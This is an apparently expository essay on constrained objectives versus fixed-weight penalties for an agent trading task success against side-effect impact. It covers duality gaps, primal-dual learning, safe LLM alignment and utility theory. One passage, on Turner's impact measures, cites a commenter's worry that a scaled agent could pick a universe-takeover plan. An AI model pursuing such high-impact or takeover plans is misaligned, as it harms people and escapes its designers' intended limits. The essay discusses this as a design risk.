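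This dual value equals the impact of the best mixture of A and B. If the agent has to commit to a single plan, its optimum is B's impact of 10, while the best bound is still 7, so the duality gap is 3. Allowing mixtures doesn't change the dual, because the L of a mixture is the average of its plans' L values, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them. This fact underlies the result of Ono and colleagues that randomizing lowers the optimum by exactly the duality gap.

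### Why convexity closes the gap

In the drawing of the menu, all policies with the same score λP − I lie on a line with slope λ. For a given λ, the agent's best policies are on the lowest such line that still touches the menu. This line crosses P = 0.95 at height q(λ). To solve the dual problem, we tilt the line to make this height as large as possible while keeping the whole menu on or above the line.

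The best line has slope 100 and passes through both A and B. If only the four plans are available, no plan lies where the line crosses 0.95, so the agent must choose B, which is three units higher. Allowing mixtures of plans makes the crossing point itself an available policy. More generally, a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so its lower edge has no dents, and a line drawn beneath it can touch it at the optimum.

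*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a problem of nearly the same form, in which a controller minimizes expected cost while keeping a system safe throughout with at least a given probability. The proof covers both finite and continuous states and actions. The combinations of cost and safety that mixtures can reach are the convex hull of those that deterministic policies can reach, meaning those points and all weighted averages of them.

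*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) establishes the same result for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It concludes that constrained problems and weighted ones trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one quantity without getting worse on another. This equivalence applies to the front as a whole and doesn't guarantee that an agent with a particular weight will choose a particular policy on it.

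Proofs of this kind usually assume that some policy exceeds the threshold. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses such a policy to bound the price. In the agent's terms, if a policy s exceeds the threshold and I* is the lowest impact that reaches it, then

λ* ≤ (I(s) − I*)/(P(s) − p).

Plan C gives a bound of 98/0.049 = 2,000, and plan B gives 3/0.03 = 100, which equals λ*. If the threshold were 0.999, no policy could exceed it, and every value of λ from 5,000 upward would solve the dual problem.

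The zero gap also depends on knowing the probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds, and the agent plans for the worst case. The gap is zero only when the bounds are equal.

### The tie at the right price

A zero duality gap means that the dual problem gives the correct minimum impact, but the designer needs the agent to choose the right policy. The table shows how the agent scores its options when the multiplier is at its correct value, just below it, and just above it.

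| Policy | 99P − I | 100P − I | 101P − I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 87.10 | 88 | 88.90 |
| A with probability 3/8, B with 5/8 | 87.05 | 88 | 88.95 |
| B | 87.02 | 88 | 88.98 |
| C | −6.10 | −5.10 | −4.10 |

At λ = 100 the agent is indifferent between A, B and every mixture of the two. It may choose A and miss the threshold, or choose B and cause three more units of impact than necessary. It chooses A at λ = 99 and B at λ = 101. No value of λ makes the mixture the only best choice, because its score is an average of A's and B's and can't be higher than both.

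Minimizing the Lagrangian at λ* isn't always enough to solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that it is "the scalarization fallacy". With λ fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every minimizer at λ* also solved the constrained problem, some deterministic policy would always solve it. But in some CMDPs, including the two-state example with left and right, every deterministic policy can be suboptimal. In those cases, some minimizers at λ* don't solve the constrained problem. Whenever the solution has to randomize, there are infinitely many minimizers.

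Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. But she must also play each move equally often to prevent Bob from profiting by changing his strategy. In the constrained problem, the opponent who sets λ plays Bob's role. If the agent settles on A, the opponent can raise L without limit by raising λ. If the agent settles on B, the opponent can raise L from 7 to 10 by cutting λ to zero. The 3/8–5/8 mixture keeps L at 7 for every λ. Once the designer writes λ = 100 into a utility function, no opponent can change λ, so the agent has no reason to prefer the mixture.

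The multiplier still narrows the choice. Ono and colleagues prove that when λ* is above zero, a mixture is optimal exactly when every plan in it is among the best at λ* and the mixture's overall success probability equals the threshold. At λ = 100, the first condition rules out C and doing nothing. Finding the odds of 3/8 and 5/8 still requires the threshold, which no longer appears in the utility.

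*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) presents CARL, a planner that makes good use of this two-part test. CARL finds λ*, collects all the policies that tie at λ*, and combines them to satisfy the constraints. It solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, while the best earlier methods, which solve a series of linear programs, solved 808. The multiplier saves a lot of computation here, but CARL still uses the original constraints in its last step.

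A designer could add a tie-breaking rule under which the agent chooses, among its highest-scoring policies, the one with the least impact that still reaches 0.95. This gives the right answer at λ = 100, but only by adding the constrained goal to the utility. It also requires λ to be exactly 100, since at 99.9 or 100.1 there is no tie to break.

### When the multiplier does work

A multiplier can single out the right policy if the threshold lies at a corner of the menu's lower edge. If p were 0.98, any λ strictly between 100 and 5,000 would make B the unique best choice, so a rough estimate of λ would be enough.

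A smoothly curved edge also avoids the tie. Schmid and colleagues note that if the front is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches, only one deterministic policy is best at λ*. Suppose the agent could choose any success probability P below 1, with an expected impact of P/(1 − P). At P = 0.95, the expected impact would be 19 and the slope would be 1/(1 − P)² = 400. An agent with λ = 400 would therefore choose exactly 0.95, while λ = 380 would lead it to choose about 0.949 and λ = 420 about 0.951. Small errors in λ cause small errors in P here, whereas in the four-plan menu a tiny change in λ around 100 moves the agent from 0.90 to 0.98.

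### A task that no weighted reward induces

In the four-plan example, the right multiplier at least rules out some of the wrong plans. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task where even the right weights do not rule out any. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time at R₁ and at least a third at R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀. It can achieve this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, which divides its time equally among the three places.

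Suppose a designer drops the constraints and instead gives the agent 1 point for each step at R₀, λ₁ points for each step at R₁ and λ₂ points for each step at R₂.

- If both λ₁ and λ₂ are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is every other step. That leaves half of its time for two places that need two thirds of it.
- If at least one of them is above 1, the agent goes to the place that pays most and stays there.
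- If both are exactly 1, every place pays the same, and every policy is optimal.

The correct policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, and the reward then doesn't help the agent choose a policy. This problem has no duality gap. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions of a constrained problem are always among the best policies at λ*, but the set of best policies may be much larger. Here it contains every policy the agent could follow, so finding the right one is as hard as solving the original problem.

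They argue that nothing about the example is contrived and expect such ties to be widespread, because constrained problems so often require randomizing.

### The price depends on the menu

The price of 100 is the slope between A and B, so it is right only while the agent has both plans. If B becomes unavailable, the cheapest way to reach 0.95 is to mix A and C, and the price rises to

(105 − 2)/(0.999 − 0.90) ≈ 1,040.

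An agent that still uses λ = 100 gives A a score of 88 and C a score of −5.1, so it falls back to A and succeeds with probability 0.90, although it could have reached the threshold. Under the chance-constrained goal, the designer could leave p at 0.95, and the agent would switch to C, or to a roughly even mixture of A and C if it could randomize.

A multiplier can also turn out too high. Suppose a designer sets λ = 1,050 while B is unavailable, so that the agent chooses C. Later B returns, and someone finds a version of C that still succeeds with probability 0.999 but has an impact of only 25. This new plan scores about 1,024 and B scores 1,019. The agent therefore accepts 15 extra units of impact to raise its success probability from 0.98 to 0.999, which is the kind of excess the threshold was meant to prevent.

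The multiplier doesn't determine the threshold. In the four-plan menu, λ* is 100 for every p strictly between 0.90 and 0.98, so a designer who wants a success probability of 0.91 would give their agent the same utility function as one who wants 0.97. But the first agent should play B one time in eight, and the second seven times in eight.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, report similar trouble in deep learning, where developers often turn a requirement into a penalty with a fixed coefficient. They argue that coefficients rarely transfer from one problem to another, because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale and shape of the quantities involved. A required level transfers more easily, since it has the same units as the quantity it limits.

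One experiment by Ramirez and colleagues closely resembles the agent's problem. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The average was at most 54% with the 14 smallest coefficients and at least 75% with the six largest. Of the coefficients that met the target, the one that came closest to it gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusted the multiplier during training. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. A designer would still have to repeat the search whenever the problem changed.

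Ramirez and colleagues also think penalties make developers harder to hold accountable. Lowering a required level from 0.95 to 0.90 visibly lowers the standard, but lowering a coefficient from 101 to 99 looks like routine tuning, even though it has the same effect in the four-plan example. They accept, however, that a penalty is often the better choice when a quantity is a soft preference or has no clear threshold. Impact fits this description better than success does, because the designer has a definite p in mind for success but usually no definite limit for impact.

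### Plans that no price selects

Requiring a deterministic policy, as designers may do for the sake of accountability, creates a further difficulty. Add a plan D to the menu, with a success probability of 0.96 and an expected impact of 9. D reaches the threshold with less impact than B, so it is now the best single plan. But the agent prefers D to A only if

0.96λ − 9 > 0.90λ − 2, which requires λ > 116.7,

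and it prefers D to B only if

0.96λ − 9 > 0.98λ − 10, which requires λ < 50.

No value of λ satisfies both conditions. At λ = 100, D scores 87, less than both A and B, so an agent would never choose D, however it breaks ties. D scores lower because it lies above the line between A and B. A mixture that chooses B three times in four and A otherwise also succeeds with probability 0.96, and its impact is only 8. An agent therefore needs D only if it can't randomize.

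Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous version of the same problem. The goal is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. A penalized version minimizes cos x + c sin x instead. For any coefficient c below 1, its solution is x = π/2, which exceeds the limit, and for any c above 1 it is x = 0, where sin x is 0 rather than ε. At c = 1 the two extremes tie, and the correct x gives a higher penalized value than either. If ε is 0.6, for example, the correct x gives cos x = 0.8. Choosing π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise would meet the limit on average and lower the expected cosine to 0.4.

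In general, a fixed weight can select only policies on the lower edge of the convex hull. To tell whether the best policy is one of these, a designer has to know the trade-off curve near the threshold, which more or less requires solving the constrained problem first.

### Penalties and budgets for impact

Alignment researchers have faced the same choice when asking how to limit an agent's impact. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2020) compares two ways to use a good impact measure. A *constrained* agent chooses the plan with the highest utility u among those with impact I of at most R. A *scaled* agent maximizes u − I/R. Turner's constraint limits impact, as Jaillet and colleagues' constraint limits cost, rather than setting a minimum for success. If utility is the probability of success P, multiplying the scaled agent's score by R gives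 RP − I, so R is the multiplier λ.

The two agents choose as follows from the four plans and D:

| Plan | Impact budgets at which the constrained agent chooses it | Prices at which the scaled agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | below 2 | below 2.2 |
| A | 2 to 9 | 2.2 to 100 |
| D | 9 to 10 | none |
| B | 10 to 105 | 100 to 5,000 |
| C | 105 and above | above 5,000 |

By Turner's Lemma 3, the constrained agent also chooses, at some R, any plan that the scaled agent chooses at some R, and both agents choose these plans in the same order as R changes. The converse is false. Some plans, such as D, add too much impact for too little utility, so the scaled agent never chooses them, although the constrained agent does at some R.

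By Theorem 4, a scaled agent switches to a plan with higher utility and higher impact when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility, which is 8/0.08 = 100 for the move from A to B. According to Theorem 8, deals get worse over time. Without access to B, an agent would switch from A to C at about 1,040. If B is available, the agent switches to it at 100. C is then compared with B rather than A, so the agent doesn't choose C until 5,000. The same menu dependence made λ = 100 miss the threshold, but here it helps, because the presence of a reasonable plan makes an extreme one less attractive. By Corollary 7, this protection ends when R is large enough that both agents simply maximize utility and choose C.

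Turner prefers scaling because it tends to keep the agent further from choosing catastrophic plans and accounts for diminishing returns. In one example, mowing a lawn earns $20 in an hour and a newspaper route earns $45 in four hours. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but it earns only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, so it is worth taking only if one values an hour at less than about $8.33. A scaled agent makes this marginal comparison automatically, while an agent with a budget of four hours takes the newspaper route.

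To set R, Turner suggests starting with a very small value and raising it slowly until the agent's plan is good enough. The margin for error then depends on how much further the setting must rise before the agent chooses a catastrophic plan. If C counts as a catastrophe, a constrained agent reaches it at 10.5 times the budget at which it first chooses B, and a scaled agent reaches it at 50 times the R. The scaled agent's larger margin comes from C's tiny gain in success probability over B and isn't guaranteed. If B succeeded only half the time and C always did, and the only alternative were to do nothing, the scaled agent would switch to B at R = 20 and to C at R = 190, which is only 9.5 times as high.

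Turner's Theorem 11 guarantees a minimum distance without a full list of plans. Suppose the designer knows that some satisfactory plan succeeds with probability 0.98, that satisfactory plans have an impact of at most 10, and that catastrophes have an impact of at least 105. With 0.95 as the lowest satisfactory probability, the sharper form of the theorem guarantees a factor of

((105 − 10)/10) × ((0.98 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95)) = 5.7.

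Since this is only a ratio, a starting value such as R = 1 isn't safe in itself. Turner recommends starting R at the impact of making a single paperclip and raising it in steps of that size.

Someone who raised R in this way and stopped at the first plan with a success probability of at least 0.95 would arrive at B without working out λ* beforehand. The agent would be maximizing a utility throughout, but the person adjusting R would apply the threshold.

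In the comments under the post, Donald Hobson objects to scaling because a scaled agent would choose a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Such a plan probably involves taking over the universe, so Hobson thinks a constraint is better. Turner replies that utility is bounded between 0 and 1, and that there is no problem if the conditions of Theorem 11 hold. Turner also says there are good theoretical reasons to avoid constraints, but grants that the safety condition is simpler for a constrained agent, since it only compares the impact of the first catastrophe with that of the first reasonable plan.

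The reply is sound when utility is a probability of success. No plan can then get more than λ points for success, so any plan with an expected impact above λ scores worse than doing nothing, whatever other plans are available. Setting λ to 100 rules out Hobson's plan, as would an impact budget. The chance-constrained goal would still require the agent to choose that plan if it were the only way to reach 0.95. An agent that falls back to A when B is no longer available fails the goal as stated, but some designers of limited agents may prefer that failure to accepting any amount of impact for the last five percentage points.

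## Can a learning agent find the right policy by adjusting the multiplier?

No fixed λ makes the agent prefer the right mixture of A and B, but a λ that keeps moving can make it alternate between them in the right proportions. Many methods for learning under constraints work this way. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, then raises λ if its success probability falls short of p and lowers λ otherwise:

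λ ← max(0, λ + η(p − P(π))).

The step size η controls how far λ moves. Researchers call such methods *primal-dual* because the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the same rule to adjust the weight that training gives to resisting corrupted inputs. Earlier methods fixed this weight in advance.

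Suppose the agent knows the four plans, always picks the best one for the current λ, and uses η = 100. Then λ rises by 5 whenever the agent picks A and falls by 3 whenever it picks B. Starting from λ = 97.5, it goes through this cycle:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 97.5 | 102.5 | 99.5 | 104.5 | 101.5 | 98.5 | 103.5 | 100.5 |
| Plan | A | B | A | B | B | A | B | B |

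After the eighth round λ is back at 97.5. The agent has picked A three times and B five times, so its average success probability is 0.95 and its average impact is 7, the optimum. But its policy in each round is either A or B, never the mixture. If the designer stops training after round 6, the agent is left with A and succeeds only 90% of the time.

### Which variable should move slowly?

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulates the problem on a very small example. An agent takes one of two actions, the first with probability x, and must minimize x subject to x ≥ 1/2. The Lagrangian is x + λ(1/2 − x), where λ is the multiplier, so the agent lowers x while λ is below 1 and raises it while λ is above 1. Meanwhile, λ rises while x is below 1/2 and falls while x is above it.

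In one run, the step sizes at the k-th update were 1/k for x and 1/√k for λ, so x moved more and more slowly relative to λ. The other run swapped them. In each run, only the slower variable converged. When λ was slower, x kept swinging between 0 and 1, the two deterministic policies.

The fast variable has time to reach its best response to the slow one. If λ is slow, the policy responds to a nearly constant λ, and with λ fixed the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic solution. If the policy is slow, λ has time to rise in response to any shortfall, so the policy in effect minimizes the worst-case Lagrangian, whose minimum is the constrained solution. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the CMDP papers that used two timescales made λ the slow variable, which was the wrong choice for finding a policy. Making the policy slow is only a partial remedy. Even in this tiny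 example, x oscillated and converged slowly, and Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of the approach.

Early guarantees were also weak. Montenegro and colleagues describe methods from 2002 and 2012 that used separate timescales and nested loops, and were proven only to converge in the limit.

### Averaging the policies

The simplest fix is to keep every policy from training and pick one at random when the agent has a task to do. Choosing among the eight rounds above gives exactly the 3/8–5/8 mixture. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by standard primal-dual theory, such a mixture comes within a chosen error ε of the optimum on the objective and on every constraint after enough updates.

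Calvo-Fullana and colleagues object that the agent must store every intermediate policy, and that the one it picks may violate the constraint badly. Storage is a bigger problem with neural networks because, as they point out, the average is over policies, not over their parameters, so the agent can't average the networks' weights instead.

The early rounds also lower the average success probability. If λ starts at 0 and never hits its floor, then after T rounds it equals η times the sum of all the shortfalls so far, so the average shortfall is λ/(ηT). With η = 1, λ has to climb to about 100, so the average success probability is still only about 0.94 after 10,000 rounds. With η = 100, the average reaches about 0.94 after 100 rounds.

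### A multiplier that keeps moving after training

Because λ records past shortfalls, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add it to the state, so that the agent can act differently at different values of λ. During training, the agent sees many combinations of states and multipliers and learns the best response to each by ordinary reinforcement learning. Once deployed, it updates λ from its own results and switches between the responses it has learned.

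Their theorem guarantees that the long-run average meets every constraint with probability one, and that the expected main reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. It assumes that

- some policy exceeds every threshold,
- no single step's reward differs from its threshold by more than B, and
- the average reward between updates of λ is an unbiased estimate of the policy's true value.

In the monitoring task, where no fixed weights single out the right policy, the agent switched between always staying at R₁ and always leaving it. On average, it spent a third of its time at R₁, as required. An ordinary primal-dual learner also met this requirement on average, but its policy changed about 8,000 rollouts after λ had passed the critical value, because it had to relearn its response each time. λ kept growing during this delay, so the temporary violations were larger. In a harder version with four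 regions, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in the respective regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

An agent that paints many cars could use the same method, with each car as one step. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so with p = 0.95 the largest difference B is 0.95 and the bound is about 0.45η. With η = 1, the agent's long-run average impact is at most about 7.45. With η = 100, the bound allows 45 extra units, which is too loose to be useful. But with η = 1, an agent that starts from λ = 0 falls about 100 successes behind its target before λ reaches 100. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the limit.

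The agent also lowers its standard after a run of successes, so one owner may get a single coat because earlier jobs went well. λ can't fall below 0, which limits how far past successes can lower the standard. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of jobs, so it doesn't help an agent with only one car to paint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that one can't stop the process and claim that the current policy is close to optimal.

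### A game with a changing reward

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats the alternation as a game between two players. In each round, a cost player sets a cost for every action in every state, and a policy player chooses a policy by considering only those costs. The cost player then revises the costs based on that policy. In the agent's problem, the cost of a plan is its impact minus λ times its success probability, and the eight rounds above are one example of how the game can be played.

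The guarantee depends on each player's *regret*, which is how much worse the player did on average than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. If the policy player's regret is at most ε and the cost player's is at most δ, the average of the policies is within ε + δ of the optimum. For standard algorithms, both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes bounded costs and an objective that is convex in the occupancy measure.

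Here the average is over occupancy measures. In a small problem, the agent can keep one running average and turn it into a single randomized policy, as it can with the linear program's solution. In a large problem, it has to estimate the occupancy measure from samples. Zahavy and colleagues derive bounds on the number of samples the policy player needs, but these bounds assume the cost player already has what it needs.

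The game can handle objectives that can't be written as a sum of per-step costs. One example is imitation, where the agent minimizes the distance between its own occupancy measure and an expert's. A designer could define impact the same way by replacing the expert with a policy that does nothing. The agent would then try to complete the task while leaving the world's states about as they would be without it.

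### Penalties for breaking the limit

Another approach is to make violations so expensive that the agent avoids them. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, keep a running total of cost in the state and subtract a penalty from the reward of any run whose total exceeds a limit. They prove that if λ is at least

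(Ψ* − Ψ̄)/(αc),

the best policy breaks the limit c with probability at most α. Here Ψ* is the best reward without any constraint, and Ψ̄ is the best reward of a policy that never breaks the limit. A violation costs at least λc, and the policy can't lose more in penalties than it could gain by breaking the limit.

For the painting agent, a violation is a failure to complete the task. None of the four plans succeeds every time, but the same argument works with C as the benchmark. If each failure costs λ, the best policy π must do at least as well as C:

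I(π) + λ(1 − P(π)) ≤ 105 + 0.001λ.

Impact can't be negative, so the failure probability is at most 0.001 + 105/λ. This bound is below 0.05 when λ exceeds about 2,143. With λ that large, the agent chooses B, which meets the threshold, rather than the best mixture.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that when the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the violation, the best policy solves a chance-constrained problem whose permitted risk depends on λ. B, for example, solves the problem for a threshold of 0.98 but not for 0.95. Their training method also adjusts the penalty. It starts with a given λ and multiplies it by 0.95 whenever all recent runs have stayed within the limit, down to a fixed minimum.

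An infinite penalty rules out violations altogether. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aim for this stricter standard in *Sauté RL*, arguing that a 99% chance of landing a plane safely may not be good enough. They add the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, rather than λ, because it directly measures how close the agent is to a violation. The task cost becomes infinite once the budget is overspent. In practice they approximate infinity with a large number n. Under mild assumptions, including bounded costs, the optimal values converge to those of the exact problem as n grows.

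### On average or every time

An agent can meet a threshold of 0.95 in several senses, and the methods above deliver different ones.

| What reaches 0.95 | Example from the four plans | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| The average over training | The agent alternates between A and B, then keeps whichever it used last | 7 during training, then 2 or 10 |
| The average over repeated tasks | The agent uses A on three of every eight cars and B on the rest | 7 |
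| The policy for a single task, before any coin toss | The agent tosses a coin with odds of 3 to 5 | 7 |
| Every plan the agent may carry out | The agent always uses B | 10 |

The first sense is of little use to someone who deploys the agent after training. The second suits a company with a fleet of cars. An owner with one car needs at least the third, and an owner who won't accept random choices needs the fourth.

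Sootla and colleagues set a stricter standard than any of these, because they require the constraint to hold on every run. No painting agent can guarantee success on every run if even C sometimes fails. An agent could guarantee that its total impact never exceeds a fixed limit, provided that some policy achieves this.

### Making the last policy the right one

Recent work has concentrated on *last-iterate* convergence, where the final policy of training is itself close to optimal. Lu and colleagues achieve this by adding a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. With a bonus of weight τ, the agent chooses each of the four plans with a probability proportional to

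exp((λP − I)/τ).

The bonus breaks the tie at λ = 100. With τ = 1 and λ ≈ 106.4, the agent chooses A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8, and almost never chooses C or does nothing. Small errors in λ no longer matter much, since the success probability is about 0.948 at λ = 105 and 0.951 at λ = 107. The bonus changes the goal slightly because it rewards randomness for its own sake, and in general this can make the policy worse by an amount proportional to τ. A smaller τ reduces this loss but also narrows the range of suitable λ.

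The proofs assume that some policy exceeds every threshold, but not that the agent may start in any state, as many earlier ones did. Lu and colleagues measure the work by the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to get within a multiple of ε of the optimum on both reward and constraints. A 2023 method by Ding and colleagues needed on the order of 1/ε⁶ for a single constraint, and a 2024 method by Müller and colleagues needed 1/ε¹⁰ for tasks of fixed length. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the new bounds are

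- 1/ε² if the agent nearly solves the policy problem before each update of λ,
- 1/ε⁵ if it makes only one policy update each time, and
- 1/ε^3.5 if it also starts from a good policy.

Halving ε therefore multiplies the work by 4, 32 and about 11 respectively. Lu and colleagues tested their method against five earlier ones, tuning each so that its final policy missed the threshold by no more than 0.001. Their method, with one policy update per round, converged fastest and didn't oscillate.

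The method also keeps λ below a bound like the bound of 2,000 for plan C. Plan C becomes the best plan only when λ reaches 5,000, so without the entropy bonus the agent would never choose it, even if λ overshot during training.

### Constraints in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average safety score above a threshold. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that standard primal-dual training has guarantees only for the average over training, but developers deploy the final model. They show that in a simple two-player game, players who each follow their own gradient spiral away from the solution.

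The remedy is an *optimistic* update, which anticipates the next gradient. If g is the current gradient and g′ the previous one, the update uses 2g − g′. Suppose the painting agent's shortfall was 0.05 in the last round and is 0.02 now. The ordinary rule would raise λ again, but the optimistic rule uses 2 × 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.01, so it starts to lower λ before the agent overshoots.

Li and colleagues prove that a bound on the error then shrinks by a constant factor each round. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy exceeds every threshold, and that the original model gives every possible response some minimum probability. The objective also penalizes moving away from the original model, which makes the best policy for each λ unique. For neural networks, they prove only that training ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

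In Li and colleagues' smallest example, a model chooses between two responses and may give the more rewarding but less safe one at most 30% of the time. Optimistic training settled at the right policy, while standard training kept oscillating. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher than the standard one on both helpfulness and safety. But they deliberately chose large step sizes that make standard training unstable, so the test is weak evidence of how the two compare when developers tune the standard method carefully.

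Two papers show other limits. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to write database queries, proves that the duality gap depends mainly on how well the network can represent the policies it needs. If the network can't represent the right mixture, a gap that randomizing would otherwise close may return. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds when the model answers instead of during training. Its objective also has a unique best policy at λ*, but there isn't enough computing power at that stage to find λ* by repeated adjustment.

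Even if the final model meets its threshold exactly, it does so only on average over prompts and responses. It can make up for harmful answers to a few prompts with very safe answers to the rest, just as the painting agent can make up for difficult cars with easy ones.

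## Does any real-valued utility rank plans as the constrained goal does?

A real-valued function can represent an agent's goal in two senses. An *ordinal representation* is any function on policies that gives a higher number to whichever policy the agent prefers. An *expected-utility representation* gives a number to each outcome and scores a policy by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The score λP − I is an expected utility, and no value of λ made it single out the best mixture of A and B. No other utility on outcomes can either. An ordinal representation exists if the agent ignores impact when it compares policies that miss the threshold.

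### Too many levels below the threshold

An ordinal utility is easy to construct for a short list of plans. The capped lexicographic goal ranks the four plans, from worst to best, as doing nothing, A, C and B, so we can assign them scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. This becomes harder when the agent can mix plans with any odds, because it then has a continuum of options.

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function represents a lexicographic order on a continuum. To see why, suppose a function U ranked every mixture of the four plans as the capped goal does. For any success probability x between 0 and 0.95, several mixtures succeed with exactly that probability but differ in impact. At x = 0.90, for example, A has an impact of 2, while a mixture of C and doing nothing has an impact of about 95. The agent prefers A, so there must be a gap between their U values.

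There is a gap like this for every x, and no two gaps overlap, because every policy with a higher x ranks above every policy with a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each x has a fraction of its own. We can put all the fractions in a numbered list, so if U existed, we could also list all the numbers between 0 and 0.95. That is impossible, so U can't exist.

The argument fails at and above the threshold, where all policies have the same capped value, 0.95. These policies form a single level, and −I ranks them correctly. The capped goal therefore lacks an ordinal representation only because it uses impact to break ties below p.

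Suppose the agent drops those tie-breaks and ranks policies that miss the threshold by success probability alone. Then this function represents its order:

- V(π) = −I(π)/(1 + I(π)) if P(π) ≥ p
- V(π) = P(π) − 2 if P(π) < p.

Every policy that reaches the threshold has V above −1, because impact is never negative, and every policy that misses it has V below −1.

V has a drawback if no policy reaches p. If the only plans available both succeeded with probability 0.90, one with an impact of 2 and the other with an impact of 200, V would score them equally. A designer who wants to keep the tie-break could round success probability down to the nearest thousandth. Let k be the number of whole thousandths in min(P, 0.95), and let

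W(π) = k − I(π)/(1 + I(π)).

Each level now has its own interval of length 1, and there are only 951 levels. The agent ignores differences in P smaller than 0.001, but it could rarely estimate P that precisely anyway.

| Policy, from worst to best | P | I | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| A | 0.90 | 2 | −1.10 | 899.33 |
| C | 0.999 | 105 | −0.991 | 949.01 |
| B | 0.98 | 10 | −0.909 | 949.09 |
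| A with probability 3/8, B with 5/8 | 0.95 | 7 | −0.875 | 949.13 |

Both functions are awkward to optimize because they jump. As P rises toward 0.95, V approaches −1.05, and at 0.95 it jumps to a value above −1. Rescaling V can't remove the jump, because no continuous function can rank policies this way. Two policies with impacts of 7 and 50 must have equal scores if they share the same P below 0.95, however close that P is to 0.95. When P is 0.95 for both, the one with an impact of 7 must score higher.

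*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) suggests that an agent could learn many goals with several objectives by following the gradient of a function like V, as long as the function is differentiable. V isn't differentiable at the threshold, where the best policy often lies. When P is below 0.95, the gradient points toward higher P regardless of impact, and when P is above 0.95, it points toward lower impact regardless of P.

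### Where independence and continuity fail

V is a score for whole policies, and it doesn't average. The mixture in the last row of the table scores −0.875, which is higher than the score of either plan in it. An expected utility can't behave this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly which preferences have an expected-utility representation. They treat each option as a *lottery*, a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a policy is a lottery in this sense. An agent's preferences have such a representation exactly when they satisfy four axioms for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

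- *Completeness*: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when it likes "X with probability α, otherwise Z" at least as much as "Y with probability α, otherwise Z", for every α above 0 and below 1.
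- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then for some α it is indifferent between Y and "X with probability α, otherwise Z".

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) motivate independence by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not yet revealed the result. The agent gets Z on heads whatever it chooses, and on tails it gets its choice of X or Y. It prefers X to Y, so it seems that it should choose X before it learns the result.

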